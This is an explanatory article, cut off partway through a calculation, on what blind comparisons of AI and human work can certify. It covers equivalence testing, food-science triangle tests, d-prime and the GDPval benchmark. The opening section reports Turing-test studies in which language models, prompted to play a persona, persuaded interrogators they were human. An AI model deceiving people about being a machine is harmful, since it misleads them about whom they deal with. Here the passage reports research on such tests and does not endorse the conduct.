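# What Blind Comparisons of AI and Human Work Can and Cannot Certify

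## What a blind comparison of work measures

In a blind comparison, a judge assesses a piece of work without knowing who or what made it. Food companies have long compared recipes this way, and orchestras have auditioned players behind a screen, so that the judges go only by taste or sound. Researchers now use the method to test whether an AI system can do a job that people are paid to do. They give the same task to the system and to a professional, remove the names from the two results, and ask someone who knows the trade which is better, which one the machine made, or whether a client would accept each one.

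An AI worker is an AI system that does tasks a paid person would otherwise do, with or without human review. A deliverable is the finished work the client receives, such as a report, a spreadsheet, a 3D model or a code change.

Blind comparison is appealing because the judge does not need to understand how the system works, and the work being judged is what the client wanted. But the results tend to be summarized as "people can't tell the difference", which can describe several quite different findings, some of them much weaker than the summary suggests.

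### From the imitation game to paid work

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a party game. An interrogator tries to tell which of two hidden players is a man and which is a woman by sending them typed questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, which made the man's score the baseline for the machine's.

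Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast, but later writers have often treated it as a pass mark. That standard is lenient, because an interrogator who is right 70% of the time can clearly detect some difference between the computer and the human.

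In Turing's test, the interrogator could ask anything and press on a suspicious answer, whereas a judge of paid work usually gets a file and has nobody to question. But the judge can check whether the file serves its purpose. A tax return is right or wrong however human its author sounds. The Turing test also rewards deception, a skill few employers want. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, a university release on his own Turing-test experiment. A later variant, the economic Turing test, has an employer decide after a trial period whether to hire a worker who may be a machine, rather than guess whether it is one.

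### Telling, preferring, accepting

A blind comparison can measure whether judges can tell which work is the AI's, whether they prefer it, and whether they would accept it.

If each judge sees one human deliverable and one from the AI and tries to identify which is which, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The AI's work is indistinguishable if the judges' accuracy is within a stated margin of 50%, above or below.

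Preference is usually reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's deliverable. A win rate needs a note on how ties were counted. Suppose judges in 100 comparisons prefer the AI's work 40 times, prefer the professional's 40 times and call 20 a draw. The AI's win rate is 40% if only outright wins count and 60% if draws count too, and a headline could use either figure.

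To assess acceptance, the judge decides whether a deliverable meets a standard, typically what a paying client would take, without comparing it to another deliverable. A deliverable can win its comparison and still be unusable because both were bad, or lose every comparison and still be good enough.

People often confuse these, and the best-known recent Turing test is a good example. Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the experiment and published it in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The 284 participants played eight rounds each. In each round, an interrogator held two five-minute text conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, then judged which was the human. One of the machines was GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI released in early 2025. When the researchers instructed it to play an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators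 picked it as the human 73% of the time.

That result is remarkable, and it passes the test in the sense of fooling people. But if GPT-4.5 were indistinguishable from a person, interrogators would have picked it as the human about 50% of the time, not 73%. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so the conversations contained a usable difference that the interrogators misread. When Jones says in the UC San Diego release that such models are easily prompted to be "indistinguishable from humans", he is using the word in its everyday sense. LLaMA-3.1-405B, a 2024 Meta model given the same instructions, came much closer to being indistinguishable in the strict sense, since interrogators picked it as the human 56% of the time.

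*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 of the longer pairs from the same conversations and asked software to say which witness was human. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these pairs, but that figure averages two opposite results. They were right 68.5% of the time against machines without a persona to play, just within Turing's 70% limit, and 39.9% of the time against machines with one, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Overall accuracy near 50% can therefore come from averaging over easy and hard opponents, rather than from machines that are each nearly indistinguishable from people.

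GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of machine text, was right in 89.4% of the pairs, but in only 59% when the machine was ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot whose text has little in common with a modern model's. Two recent language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, identified ELIZA every time but were right less than 60% of the time against the personas. All the AI witnesses were from early 2025 or before, and Hager and colleagues note that the best judges were newer than the models they judged, which may have helped them. Still, all of these judges used only what was in the conversations. "Indistinguishable" therefore always means indistinguishable to a particular judge, and it depends on judge sensitivity, the probability that a judge notices a real difference.

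Preference also depends on the judge. A study by researchers at Michigan, Stony Brook and Columbia compared fiction by people with fiction by AI. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns authors' voice, even experts prefer it*, writing experts judged the human stories better when the AI had only simple instructions, while many everyday readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained the AI on authors' books, even the experts often preferred its writing.

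### Why the judges must not know

If a judge knows that a machine wrote the report, the verdict reflects both the quality of the report and the judge's opinion of machines. Researchers can separate the two effects by telling some judges the wrong source.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University did this in *Bot or not*, published in Judgment and Decision Making in 2026. In their first study, each reader got one short story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. The researchers told half of the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had. Because this label varied independently of the real author, they could measure the effect of each. The preprint reports 1,498 readers and the published version 1,682.

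Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. Readers also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, so the AI's stories did best when they were labelled as human work. If readers had seen only honestly labelled stories, the label would have lowered the AI's ratings while the writing raised them, and nobody could have said how much each contributed to the final gap.

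The penalty for an AI label seems hard to reduce. Justin Berg and his co-authors tested for it between March 2023 and June 2024 in 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, in which readers judged identical text. They tried, among other things, to humanise the AI or present the story as a collaboration, but Berg reports in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Attitudes may have changed since mid-2024, but the Villanova result suggests that the penalty has not gone away.

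Removing the label does not always blind the judges, though. If the AI has a recognisable style, they may guess the source and apply the penalty anyway. This is a reason to ask judges, after they give their verdicts, where they think each deliverable came from, even in a study that measures only quality.

There is also a case for telling judges who made the work. Real clients often know what they are buying, and some readers want a novel to come from a person, just as some buyers want a table to be handmade. For them the source is part of the product, so a blind test leaves out something they would pay for, though how much they would pay is less clear. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which readers spent as much time and money on a story labeled as AI-written as on one labeled as human-written, whatever they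 said about their preferences. The label can therefore lower a story's rating without reducing its sales. A blind comparison is the right way to judge the work itself, but a poor way to predict how buyers who know the source will behave.

### Finding no difference

*Bot or not* included two further studies, in which 905 people read stories by AI and by people and guessed who had written each, doing no better than chance. The Star reported this under the headline *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). That natural reading has a gap that also appears in much of the research on blind comparisons.

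Suppose ten judges each see one pair of deliverables and try to pick the one that the AI made, and that they would be right 70% of the time in the long run. By the usual convention, the researcher reports a difference only if guessing would produce such a high score less than 5% of the time. With ten judges, that takes nine right answers, because guessers will get eight or more about 5.5% of the time. Judges who are right 70% of the time will get nine or ten in only 15% of such experiments. In the other 85%, the researcher will report "no significant difference" even though there is a large one.

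A worse experiment is more likely to find no difference. With four judges, no score could count as a difference, because guessing produces a perfect score one time in sixteen, or 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Power is the chance that a test reaches the right conclusion when a stated condition holds. The ten-judge test has 15% power to detect judges who are right 70% of the time, so a null result from a test like that provides almost no information.

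To show that two things are alike, the researcher must reverse the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference from human work that will count as no difference. If the margin is ten percentage points, any identification rate between 40% and 60% counts as guessing, and an equivalence test tries to rule out every rate outside that band. Ten judges are too few for this. Even if exactly five of them are right, true rates from about 22% to 78% remain compatible with the result at the usual 5% standard. That range includes both 27% and 73%, the figures that are of interest because of Jones and Bergen's test.

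With 100 judges and 50 right answers, the range shrinks to roughly 41% to 59%. That fits inside the band, so the work passes, but only narrowly, since 48 or 52 right answers would have failed. Judges who are truly guessing score between 49 and 51 in fewer than a quarter of such experiments. So this test also has low power, but it leads to the opposite error, because work that deserved a certificate would usually fail. Food scientists face the same problem whenever they change a recipe, and they have worked out how many judgments are enough.

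Often the only concern is whether the AI's work is worse. An employer who wants to know whether the AI's reports are as good as the staff's will not mind if they are better. A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version of an equivalence test, and it rules out only that the new option is worse by more than the margin. It suits comparisons that measure preference or acceptance. Both directions matter when the comparison measures whether judges can tell the two apart, as the 73% result shows.

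Researchers still commonly infer "no difference" from "not significant." Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news articles by human writers and by six language models. They base their conclusion that people cannot reliably tell the two apart on a p-value above 0.05. Such a p-value means only that chance could fairly easily have produced a gap of the size they saw. The conclusion may well be true, and a sample this large might have ruled out all but a fairly small gap. But a reader cannot tell from the p-value whether the study ruled out a gap of two points or only one of ten.

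The designer also has to set the margin by judgment rather than by formula, based on how much harm a difference would do and to whom. That choice should come before any results are seen, since almost any data will pass if the margin can be widened afterward.

### The five parts of a certificate

Anyone who wants to rely on a blind comparison, such as an employer or a regulator, needs it to work as a certificate, meaning a claim specific enough to be wrong. Such a certificate has to state five things.

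1. The task population, meaning all the tasks about which it makes a claim. The tested tasks are a sample of these, and extra judges do not make up for a small sample. The first Villanova study had well over a thousand readers but only six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. It gives a precise picture of those six and a much vaguer one of short fiction.

2. The judges: who they were, what they knew, and what they could do with the work. In the Villanova guessing studies, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI did better at spotting its stories, and people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about fiction did not. A panel of novelists would have been an understandable choice there and perhaps a poor one.

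3. The question asked, whether that was to identify the AI's work, to choose the better deliverable or to decide whether a client would accept it. If the question was about preference, this includes the treatment of ties.

4. The margin, in units that mean something to the person relying on it, and whether it applies in one direction or both.

5. The confidence, which is how rarely the procedure would certify work that it should have refused. At 95% confidence, if the true difference were as large as the margin or larger, the test would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time. Power is a separate matter. It belongs in the plan for the test, and anyone reading a failed one needs it to know whether the work fell short or the panel was too small.

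## The triangle test: how many judgments show that two products are alike

Food makers often change a recipe because an ingredient has become expensive or a factory has new equipment, and they usually hope customers won't notice. Many check with a triangle test. A taster gets three samples, two from one recipe and one from the other, and picks the odd one out. The test began in quality control for whiskey and beer, according to *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques*, and later spread to other food and drink.

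The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes rules for the triangle test as ISO 4120. The current edition, *Sensory analysis* (2021), extended the rules beyond food and drink and has been under periodic review since January 2026.

Under these rules, staff prepare the samples out of the tasters' sight and label them with random codes. Tasters work without talking to each other. If the recipes are A and B, there are six possible orders (ABB, AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA and BAB), and staff use each equally often. Tasters who notice no difference must guess. Staff don't ask tasters afterwards which sample they liked, because having just picked one as odd could bias the answer.

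The test works only if each product is uniform, like jam from a single pot. Two reports by the same consultant differ, so a judge could find an odd one out among three reports for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers who compare AI and human work therefore usually show judges pairs or single items. The same arithmetic applies to these designs with small changes, but it is easiest to follow in the triangle test.

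### Correcting for lucky guesses

A taster who notices nothing still picks the odd sample one time in three. To allow for this, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2018), a similar standard from an American standards body, uses a simple model. A share of people, pd, truly perceive the difference and always answer correctly, and everyone else guesses. The share of correct answers, Pc, is then

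Pc = pd + (1 − pd)/3

If 20 people in 100 can taste the difference, they give 20 correct answers and the other 80 give about 27 by guessing, so the share of correct answers (Pc) is about 47%. Subtracting one third from Pc and dividing the result by two thirds gives an estimate of pd, the share of people who can taste the difference. A panel that gets 60% right has an estimated pd of 40%.

A food company that wants to show that two products are alike uses pd as its margin, the largest share of people it will allow to notice the change. ISO calls two products similar if any perceptible difference is small enough for one to replace the other, and adds, "It is not possible to prove that two products are identical."

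ASTM describes a pd below 25% as small and one above 35% as large. *Unveiling the Aromas and Sensory Evaluation of Hakko Sobacha*, a study of a fermented drink, set its limit at 20%. For a product with a million loyal customers, that limit means accepting that up to 200,000 of them might notice a difference.

The value of pd also depends on who the tasters are. ASTM recommends using tasters of proven ability to protect quality, and people of unknown ability to predict what ordinary consumers will notice. The same choice arises with AI work, where judges can miss real flaws.

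### Nine right answers out of twenty

Suppose 20 people try the old and new recipes, and nine pick the odd sample. ISO requires at least 11 correct answers to conclude, at the 5% level, that people can perceive a difference. If all 20 were guessing, nine or more would be correct about 19% of the time, so the company reports no significant difference and ships the new recipe.

Nine out of 20 is 45%, which corresponds to an estimated pd of 17.5%. That is already close to the 20% limit, and the estimate is very uncertain. To see how large pd could be, find the value of Pc at which a panel would get nine or fewer right only 5% of the time. It is about 65%, and

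pd = (0.653 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.48

So the result is compatible with nearly half the population tasting the difference. A quicker formula in the 2020 draft of the ISO standard, which approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve, gives 45%.

A panel of 20 will also usually miss a smaller difference. If pd is 20%, the panel will reach 11 correct answers in only 30% of tests.

In *Microwave Roasting as an Alternative to Convection Roasting*, a trained panel compared dark chocolate made from microwave-roasted cocoa beans with dark chocolate made from convection-roasted beans. The researchers ran 51 triangle tests over three sessions. The first session (18 tests) and the third (16 tests) each showed a significant difference, as did all 51 tests combined, but the second session (17 tests) did not. If the researchers had run only the second session, they might have concluded that microwave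 roasting made no difference.

### How many tasters are enough

To plan a test for likeness, the company has to choose a limit on pd and two risks. Suppose it chooses a limit of 20%, a 5% risk of declaring the recipes alike when pd is actually 20%, and a 10% risk of failing to declare them alike when they are identical.

Identical recipes will produce 33.3% correct answers on average, and recipes at the limit will produce 46.7%. The pass mark has to lie in this gap of 13.3 percentage points, far enough above 33.3% that identical recipes rarely fail by chance and far enough below 46.7% that recipes at the limit rarely pass by chance.

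With n tasters, the share of correct answers varies from panel to panel with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share. That comes to 0.471/√n for identical recipes and 0.499/√n for recipes at the limit. On a normal curve, 90% of results fall below a point 1.282 standard deviations above the average, and 5% fall below a point 1.645 standard deviations under it. The two distances together must fill the gap:

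1.282 × 0.471/√n + 1.645 × 0.499/√n = 0.133

This gives √n = (0.604 + 0.821)/0.1333 = 10.69, so n = 114.2, and the company needs 115 tasters.

If the limit is 10%, the share of correct answers at the limit is 40% and the gap shrinks to 6.7 points. Then √n = (0.604 + 0.806)/0.0667 = 21.15, and n, the number of tasters, rises to 448. Halving the limit roughly quadruples n because n is roughly proportional to 1/gap².

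This is the method for similarity tests in Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, a guide to a statistical software package. Christensen prefers exact calculations, which are easy for a computer. The exact numbers in ASTM's table are slightly higher:

| Limit on pd | Correct answers at the limit | Tasters, by approximation | Tasters, exact |
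|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53.3% | 51 | 54 |
| 20% | 46.7% | 115 | 119 |
| 10% | 40.0% | 448 | 457 |

With 119 tasters, the recipes pass if 46 or fewer answers are correct. Guessers would average about 40.

ISO says that testing for a difference typically takes 24 to 30 people, and testing for similarity about 60. Sixty is reasonable if the limit is 30%. According to a table in the 2020 draft, the recipes then pass with up to 25 correct answers, and identical recipes will pass about 93% of the time. If the limit is 20%, the recipes pass with at most 21 correct answers, and identical recipes will fail about a third of the time.

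All these plans assume that the two recipes are identical, but a changed recipe seldom matches the original exactly. If 10% of people can really taste the change, the recipe is well within a 20% limit, but the test with 119 tasters will pass it only about 42% of the time. Christensen gives a similar example for the duo-trio test, in which the taster decides which of two samples matches a reference. With 100 judgments and a limit of one third, identical products pass 96% of the time, but products with a pd of 20% pass only 38% of the time. A company that expects a small difference needs a larger panel than the table lists.

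### Why the same ten tasters are not enough

Ten people can produce 120 judgments by doing the test 12 times each. ISO accepts repeated judgments in a test for difference, but warns against treating them as independent in a test for similarity.

The reason is that in a test for difference, we start by assuming that nobody can taste the difference between the products. Every answer is then a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right, no matter who gives it. In a test for similarity, we start by assuming that some people can taste the difference, and a small panel may happen to include none of them.

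Suppose 20% of people always notice the difference and the rest never do. About 11% of ten-person panels will contain nobody who notices (0.8 to the tenth power), and about 27% will contain exactly one. With 120 judgments from ten people, a recipe at the 20% limit will pass in about 20% of tests, four times the risk the company thought it was taking. More tastings by the same ten people can't fix this, because they give no information about anyone else.

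### Sample sizes for win rates

The same method gives sample sizes for two-way preference tests. Suppose judges must pick a winner, so there are no ties, and a researcher wants to show that the AI's win rate is within five percentage points of 50%.

The test now has to rule out both 45% and 55%, each with a 5% risk of error. With 80% power, an AI whose true win rate is exactly 50% will fail 20% of the time, half of the time for scoring too high and half for scoring too low. Because each side gets 10% of the failures, the figure of 1.282 applies again. The standard deviation is close to 0.5/√n throughout this range, so

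(1.282 + 1.645) × 0.5/√n = 0.05

This gives √n = 29.3, so n is about 857 independent judgments. The AI passes if its observed win rate is between about 47.8% and 52.2%. A ten-point margin requires 215 judgments and an observed win rate between about 45.6% and 54.4%.

In a non-inferiority test, all the failures are on one side, so 0.842 replaces 1.282, and the number of judgments needed falls to 619 for a five-point margin and 155 for ten points. An AI that is better than the human is easier to certify. If its true win rate is 55%, about 155 judgments are enough to show that the rate is above 45%.

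These figures apply to independent judgments, and several experts' grades of the same pair of deliverables are not independent. A few hundred comparisons also provide little evidence about errors that occur once in many thousands of tasks.

A win rate of 50% can also hide an obvious difference. If half the clients want a two-page report and half want twenty pages, a short AI report and a long one from a consultant will split the votes evenly, even though every judge could tell them apart. The triangle test avoids this problem because judges pick the sample that differs from the other two, not the one they prefer.

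### Measuring a difference with d′

The guessing model is convenient but crude. It assumes that each person either always perceives a difference or always guesses, which Christensen says is almost always unreasonable. The same person may notice a faint difference in one tasting and miss it in the next. The value of pd also depends on the format of the test, so two studies that use different formats can report very different values for the same pair of products.

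Food scientists therefore also use d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, trace it to signal detection theory, which engineers applied to radar during the Second World War. A radar receiver picks up random electrical noise even when there is no aircraft, and an aircraft is harder to spot when its signal is weaker relative to that noise.

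Taste is noisy too, so the same drink can seem slightly sweeter on one sip than on the next. Saliva dilutes it by varying amounts, and the taster remembers the last sample imperfectly. Many sips of one drink would give a bell curve of perceived sweetness, and a sweeter drink would give a second curve centred at a higher value. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and nobody can tell the drinks apart.

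A taster who gets one sample of each drink and has to say which is sweeter will be correct 76% of the time if d′ is 1. The formula is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a point. The √2 is there because the taster compares two noisy impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either one does.

In a triangle test, with the same d′ of 1, tasters answer correctly only 42% of the time. The taster doesn't know what kind of difference to look for, so they have to judge which sample is furthest from the other two. Because their impressions are noisy, two samples of the same drink can easily seem further apart than two samples of different drinks. A taster who knows that the difference is sweetness can just pick the sweeter one.

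| d′ | Correct in a two-way choice (guessing: 50%) | Correct in a triangle test (guessing: 33%) | pd in a triangle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 36% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 76% | 42% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 51% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 60% | 41% |

The effect on sample size is large. By the normal approximation, detecting a d′ of 1 with 80% power takes a little over 20 judgments in the two-way choice and about 200 in the triangle test. For a d′ of 0.9, Christensen's exact calculation shows that a triangle test needs 297 judgments to reach 80% power. With 300 judgments, the power falls to 77%, because the number of correct answers required rises in whole steps and the three extra judgments raise it by one.

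A pd limit of 20% in a triangle test is looser than it sounds. It corresponds to a d′ of about 1.29, at which people who knew what to look for would choose correctly between the two products about 82% of the time. With a limit of 10%, they would still be correct about 73% of the time. So a product can pass a triangle test yet be easy to tell apart once people learn what gives it away. The same can happen with AI work, since a judge who has learned a system's habits can look for them.

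A similarity test can also need few people because it allows a large difference between the products, so the number of judges means little unless we know how large a difference was allowed. In *Raw and Cooked Quality of Gilthead Seabream Fillets*, researchers used a tetrad test, in which each person sorts four samples into two matching pairs. They planned a similarity test around a d′ of 1.2 and calculated that 32 people would be enough. A difference of that size is large enough that people would be right 80% of the time in a two-way choice.

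Comparisons between formats also assume that d′ stays the same when the format changes, which may not be true. In theory, a version of the tetrad test called the Specified Tetrad is only slightly more sensitive than the two-way choice, and some researchers had argued that this advantage didn't justify the extra samples. *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* reports a large experiment in which the Specified Tetrad was significantly more sensitive than the two-way choice. Theory is a good guide to which format to try, but it is safer to base the sample size on a pilot study with the real judges.

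### SlideForge and a negative d′

Judges of AI work often see one item at a time and say whether a machine made it. The share of AI items they catch is then hard to interpret, because a suspicious judge will catch most of them by calling nearly everything AI. Signal detection theory corrects for this by also counting false alarms, which here are human items that judges call AI. The formula is

d′ = z(share of AI items called AI) − z(share of human items called AI)

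where z is the position on a normal curve below which that share lies. It is zero for 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones.

In *SLIDEFORGE*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test SlideForge, a system that takes presentation slides apart and rebuilds them in editable form. Eight people classified single slides as human-made or AI-made, and nobody saw two versions of the same slide. They judged the human originals and versions rebuilt by SlideForge, SlideCoder (an earlier research system) and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent).

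| Who made the slide | Called AI | z | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (originals) | 23.6% | −0.72 | |
| SlideForge | 10.7% | −1.24 | −0.52 |
| SlideCoder | 33.3% | −0.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Code | 77.4% | 0.75 | 1.47 |

Claude Code's slides were easy to spot. A d′ of 1.47 means that judges who saw one of its slides next to a human original would pick out the AI's about 85% of the time. This also shows that the judges could recognise machine-made slides when the signs were strong enough.

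SlideForge's d′ is negative because judges labeled its slides as AI-made less often than the originals. In a side-by-side choice, a d′ of −0.52 would mean identifying the AI's slide only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If that is the true value, the judges could perceive a difference but misinterpreted it. Perhaps SlideForge's slides were tidier, and the judges took untidiness as a sign of AI. Similarly, judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which converts to a d′ of about −0.87.

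A triangle test can't produce a true d′ below zero. It asks which of three samples is the odd one out, and that question has no direction, so a judge who perceives the difference can't get it backwards. A score below one third is due to chance. Christensen notes that negative values are possible in preference tests, where the judge's answer has a direction. "Which one did the AI make?" also has a direction, so a judge can perceive the difference and still choose wrongly because of a mistaken belief about what AI work looks like.

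Zheng and colleagues cautiously interpret the negative value as no evidence that SlideForge's slides are easier to detect than human ones. They also report that the gap between 10.7% and 23.6% is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Both statements are fair, but neither shows that the slides are indistinguishable from the originals. The paper gives percentages rather than counts, but 3 out of 28 SlideForge slides and 17 out of 72 originals would produce both the percentages and the p-value. If those are the counts, the 95% range for d′ is about −1.2 to 0.2.

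The upper end of that range is a d′ of 0.2, at which judges would pick out SlideForge's slide only about 55% of the time in a side-by-side choice. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these judges could not recognise its work as machine-made. But the lower end, a d′ of −1.2, is a difference almost as large as Claude Code's, in the opposite direction. The range also treats all the judgments as independent, though they came from only eight people. To show with 80% power that d′ is within 0.5 of zero, the researchers would need about 130 judgments of SlideForge's slides and 130 of originals, preferably each from a different person.

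## GDPval: experts compare AI and human work in 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval applies blind comparison to whole pieces of office work, judged by people who do that work for a living. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task would take a professional about seven hours on average. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), which the researchers used to choose the occupations.

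GDPval covers occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes those with the highest total wages, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the tasks are digital. The task lists come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. The 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants, software developers, nurses, concierges and private detectives.

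Professionals then wrote the tasks from their own work. They had 14 years' experience on average, and the researchers accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each writer supplied a request, usually with reference files, and a finished deliverable to compare with the AI's work. In a conference poster on *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) give the example of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, who has to turn written steps and screenshots into a branded PDF on how to book lodging at the club.

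The 2025 scores come from 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and reference files, ranks the unlabeled deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. A comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model, or about a working year of expert time.

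Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the expense is worthwhile because statistics on adoption and growth lag behind what a technology can do. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy, so testing AI's work directly gives earlier warning. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) adds that exam-style tests and coding competitions often fall short of everyday work. Expert graders can also judge structure, style and relevance, which are hard to put in an answer key. Few earlier benchmarks had these advantages across so many kinds of job.

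### Scores from 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's.

That figure counts ties in the AI's favour, so parity is above 50%. If two equally skilled professionals tie in a share t of their comparisons, each wins or ties in (1 + t)/2 of them, which is 55% if they tie in a tenth of comparisons and 60% if they tie in a fifth. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further from parity than 47.6% suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark scores, charts outright wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. A more direct way to measure parity would be to have a second professional do each task and include that deliverable in the comparisons.

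Scores rose quickly. The poster, for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, puts the top model at roughly 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives these figures for April:

| Model | Developer | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons with professionals' work. Unless about 70% or more of them were ties, the judges preferred its work on these tasks more often than the professionals'. OpenAI does not say whether the judges were people or software.

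The professionals had worked without AI, though many of their colleagues now use it. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same 220 tasks and compared its work with that of experts working alone and experts using AI. It matched or beat the experts using AI about half as often as it did those working alone. The judge was an AI model that agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But an employer whose staff already use AI would want the comparison with experts who use it too.

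By July 2026, OpenAI had dropped the wins-or-ties rate from its table of professional benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports GDPval-AA, a version from the independent tester Artificial Analysis that gives each model an Elo rating, a system from chess that ranks contestants by their results against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, so by the usual chess formula it would win about 81% of their contests. Neither rating shows how the model compares with a professional.

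OpenAI's later launches have featured Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows. It appears in the September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that November's GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on it by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost. Changing tests makes sense once a score passes 80%, because little room remains to tell the best models apart. Current models would probably beat GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval. But an employer deciding who should do a job needs a human baseline, which a ranking of models does not provide.

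### How much 1,980 comparisons are worth

The sample sizes for win rates in the triangle-test section were calculated for independent judgments. GDPval's nine comparisons per task aren't independent because they share a request and a human deliverable. If that deliverable is poor, the AI will tend to win all nine.

Let ρ be the correlation between two comparisons of the same task, and let σ² be the variance of a single one. The average of m comparisons then has the variance

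[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term in the numerator is the sum of the variances of the m comparisons, and the second is the sum of the covariances over the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. If the comparisons were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing m by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative.

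For GDPval, m is 9, so if ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. The 1,980 comparisons then provide as much information as 396 independent ones.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective judgments | 95% range around 47.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,980 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 762 | ±3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 5 | 396 | ±4.9 points |
| 1 | 9 | 220 | ±6.6 points |

Patwardhan and colleagues do not report ρ, but their data on grader agreement, discussed below, suggest that 0.5 is a little cautious. About 400 effective judgments are well above the 155 needed for a non-inferiority test with a ten-point margin, but below the 619 needed for a five-point margin. If OpenAI used a similar number of comparisons in 2026, the 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

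Adding more graders per task would hardly help. If ρ is 0.5, three comparisons of a task provide as much information as 1.5 independent judgments, nine provide as much as 1.8, and no number of comparisons can provide more than two judgments' worth. Judging one attempt at each of the 1,320 tasks once would take a third less expert time than the 1,980 comparisons and could yield more than three times as much information about the average. Single judgments would not show how often graders disagree, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison on just some of the tasks.

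The results for single occupations are much less precise. Five tasks with nine comparisons each make 45 comparisons, but if ρ is 0.5, these give only as much information as nine independent ones. The 95% range around a score of 50% is then about 33 points either way.

If the graders are unanimous, so that each task has one clear winner, an AI that wins all five tasks in an occupation has shown, at 95% confidence, only that it would win more than about 55% of such tasks. If the AI and the professionals were evenly matched everywhere, one side would still win all five tasks in nearly three of the 44 occupations on average. Patwardhan and colleagues chart a score for every occupation, but the scores for individual occupations, such as lawyers or pharmacists, are mostly noise. Their charts by sector are somewhat better, with about 25 tasks each, but the uncertainty is still around 15 points either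 way.

### How far the judges agreed

Agreement between graders who judged the same deliverable averaged 70.8%, on a measure that gives partial credit. A verdict for the AI scores 1, a verdict for the human 0 and a tie 0.5. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a verdict for either side paired with a tie counts as half an agreement.

Graders who ignored the work entirely would also agree fairly often. If they choose the AI and the human equally often and call a tie in a share t of cases, their average agreement is (1 + t²)/2. That is 50% with no ties and 56% if a third of the verdicts are ties. The correction for chance works as it does in the triangle test:

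(70.8 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.42

(70.8 − 55.6)/(100 − 55.6) = 0.34

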